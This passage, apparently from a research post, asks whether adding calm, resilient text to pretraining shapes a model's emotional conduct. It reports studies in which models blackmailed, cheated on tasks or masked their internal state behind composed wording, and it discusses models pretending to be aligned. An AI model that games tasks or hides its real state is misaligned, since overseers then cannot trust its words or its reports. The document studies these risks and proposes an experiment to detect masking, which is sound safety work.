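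Researchers haven't settled how early this text has to appear. Minder and colleagues found that comments added near the end of pretraining did not improve results on moral dilemmas. In *Alignment Pretraining*, however, a final billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic documents, lowered the post-trained model's misbehaviour rate to 15%, almost as low as when the documents were added throughout. Late training takes much less compute, since a developer can apply it to an existing base model and try again if the result sounds wrong.

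### From conduct to tone

All these experiments concern conduct, which is easier to specify than tone. A model either blackmails the executive or doesn't, but the right reply to someone whose dog died that morning and who doesn't know what to do with the dog's things depends on the person. One person would want sympathy, and another would want the address of an animal shelter that takes blankets. A rule that the reply should be "composed" excludes sobbing but still allows a cold reply.

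Developers have some experience with vague standards. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it advises users about ethical dilemmas. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, the trained model's rate of misbehaviour was 19 times as high. A developer could also rewrite replies to fit a description of good emotional support. But the researchers could tell that their rewriting worked because they could count a clear kind of misbehaviour. To judge tone, the developer would need people to read the results, and those readers would sometimes disagree.

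They also found that examples of good conduct weren't enough by themselves. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptation only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%. This suggests that text added to shape a model's emotional register should show people keeping their temper and their reasons for doing so.

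The best evidence that emotional text can change more than wording comes from fine-tuning. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one belief about the self, such as being worthless or capable. The models then chose among six replies to each new situation, one for each belief. On kinds of question the training hadn't covered, such as how to cope with a problem or explain it, they chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

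The training also affected unrelated tasks. The researchers went back to factual questions that the models had got right before this training. Models given the reactions of someone who felt incapable now replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models given those of someone who felt capable. So a dejected voice in the training text can make a model less useful, and it seems reasonable to hope that a resilient one would make it more useful.

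Pretraining would probably weaken the effect. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the reactions with reactions based on another belief, the trained belief became less distinct, and a web corpus contains millions of people with conflicting beliefs about themselves. The researchers also found that, in one Llama model, the same sentences produced a shift of 22 points when presented as the model's own replies, 16.5 as another person's thoughts, and 11 as examples on a therapy worksheet. A self-help article in the corpus is more like the worksheet. Marking one consistent speaker, as Minder and colleagues did, might prevent some of this dilution, but nobody has tried it with a character defined by its emotions.

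### Whether the model would only hide its distress

A more serious objection to adding calm text is that the model might learn to sound calm while something like desperation still drives its behaviour. Anthropic warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them, a form of deception that could spread to other behaviour.

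Anthropic's steering experiments show that a model's words can fail to reflect its internal state. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" sometimes made it cheat while its reasoning stayed composed, whereas steering it away from "calm" produced as much cheating, along with capitalised outbursts. The researchers caused this mismatch by changing the model's activations, so the result doesn't show that training on calm text would cause it too.

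The worry that a model will learn to mask its emotional state applies more to post-training than to pretraining. If a developer penalises a pretrained model for outbursts, the penalty applies only to its words, so the model can avoid it by hiding its state. Pretraining has no such penalty because it rewards a model only for predicting text accurately. But a model may still learn masking if that helps it predict text, and human writing contains many examples. In a novel where a humiliated clerk thanks his employer and then burns down the warehouse, representing the clerk's rage as he gives thanks helps the model predict what he does next.

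So the effect of added text probably depends on what happens after the calm words. Suppose an engineer's code fails for the third time and she writes a composed message to her manager. If she then asks for more time, she was probably calm, but if she quietly fakes the test results, the message more likely hid desperation. A document that ends with the message fits either explanation, so thousands of such documents would teach the model how composed people sound but not how calm people act. This is a reason to prefer longer texts that show what people go on to decide.

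The text could also show emotion. The engineer might write that she is frustrated and tempted to cut a corner, then explain why she won't. Similarly, the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* often showed an AI system considering the bad option before rejecting it. Text like this is compatible with Anthropic's view that models should visibly express what they represent. Removing angry and desperate writing while adding this text would be a mistake, because it would leave the model with fewer ways to express those states, and the results on conduct suggest that removing it would do little to improve conduct.

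Pretraining on such text wouldn't rule out masking later, because most developers will still correct a model's tone during post-training, but they might have less to correct. *Alignment Pretraining* similarly suggests that a model that starts close to the desired values is less likely to pick up other goals early in post-training and pretend to be aligned. The researchers haven't tested that, and it's also unknown whether it holds for emotion.

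An experiment could distinguish masking from regulation. Researchers would train one model with added examples of resilience and another with the same amount of unemotional text. They would then give both a series of impossible tasks and record what each model writes, how active its "desperate" vector is and how often it cheats. If the first model writes more calmly than the second but its vector is just as active and it cheats just as often, it has learned to mask. If its vector is also less active and it cheats less, the added text has probably changed more than how the model writes. Models with 6.9 billion parameters are too weak for demanding coding tasks, but the number puzzles that Soligo and colleagues used to frustrate Gemma might be enough.
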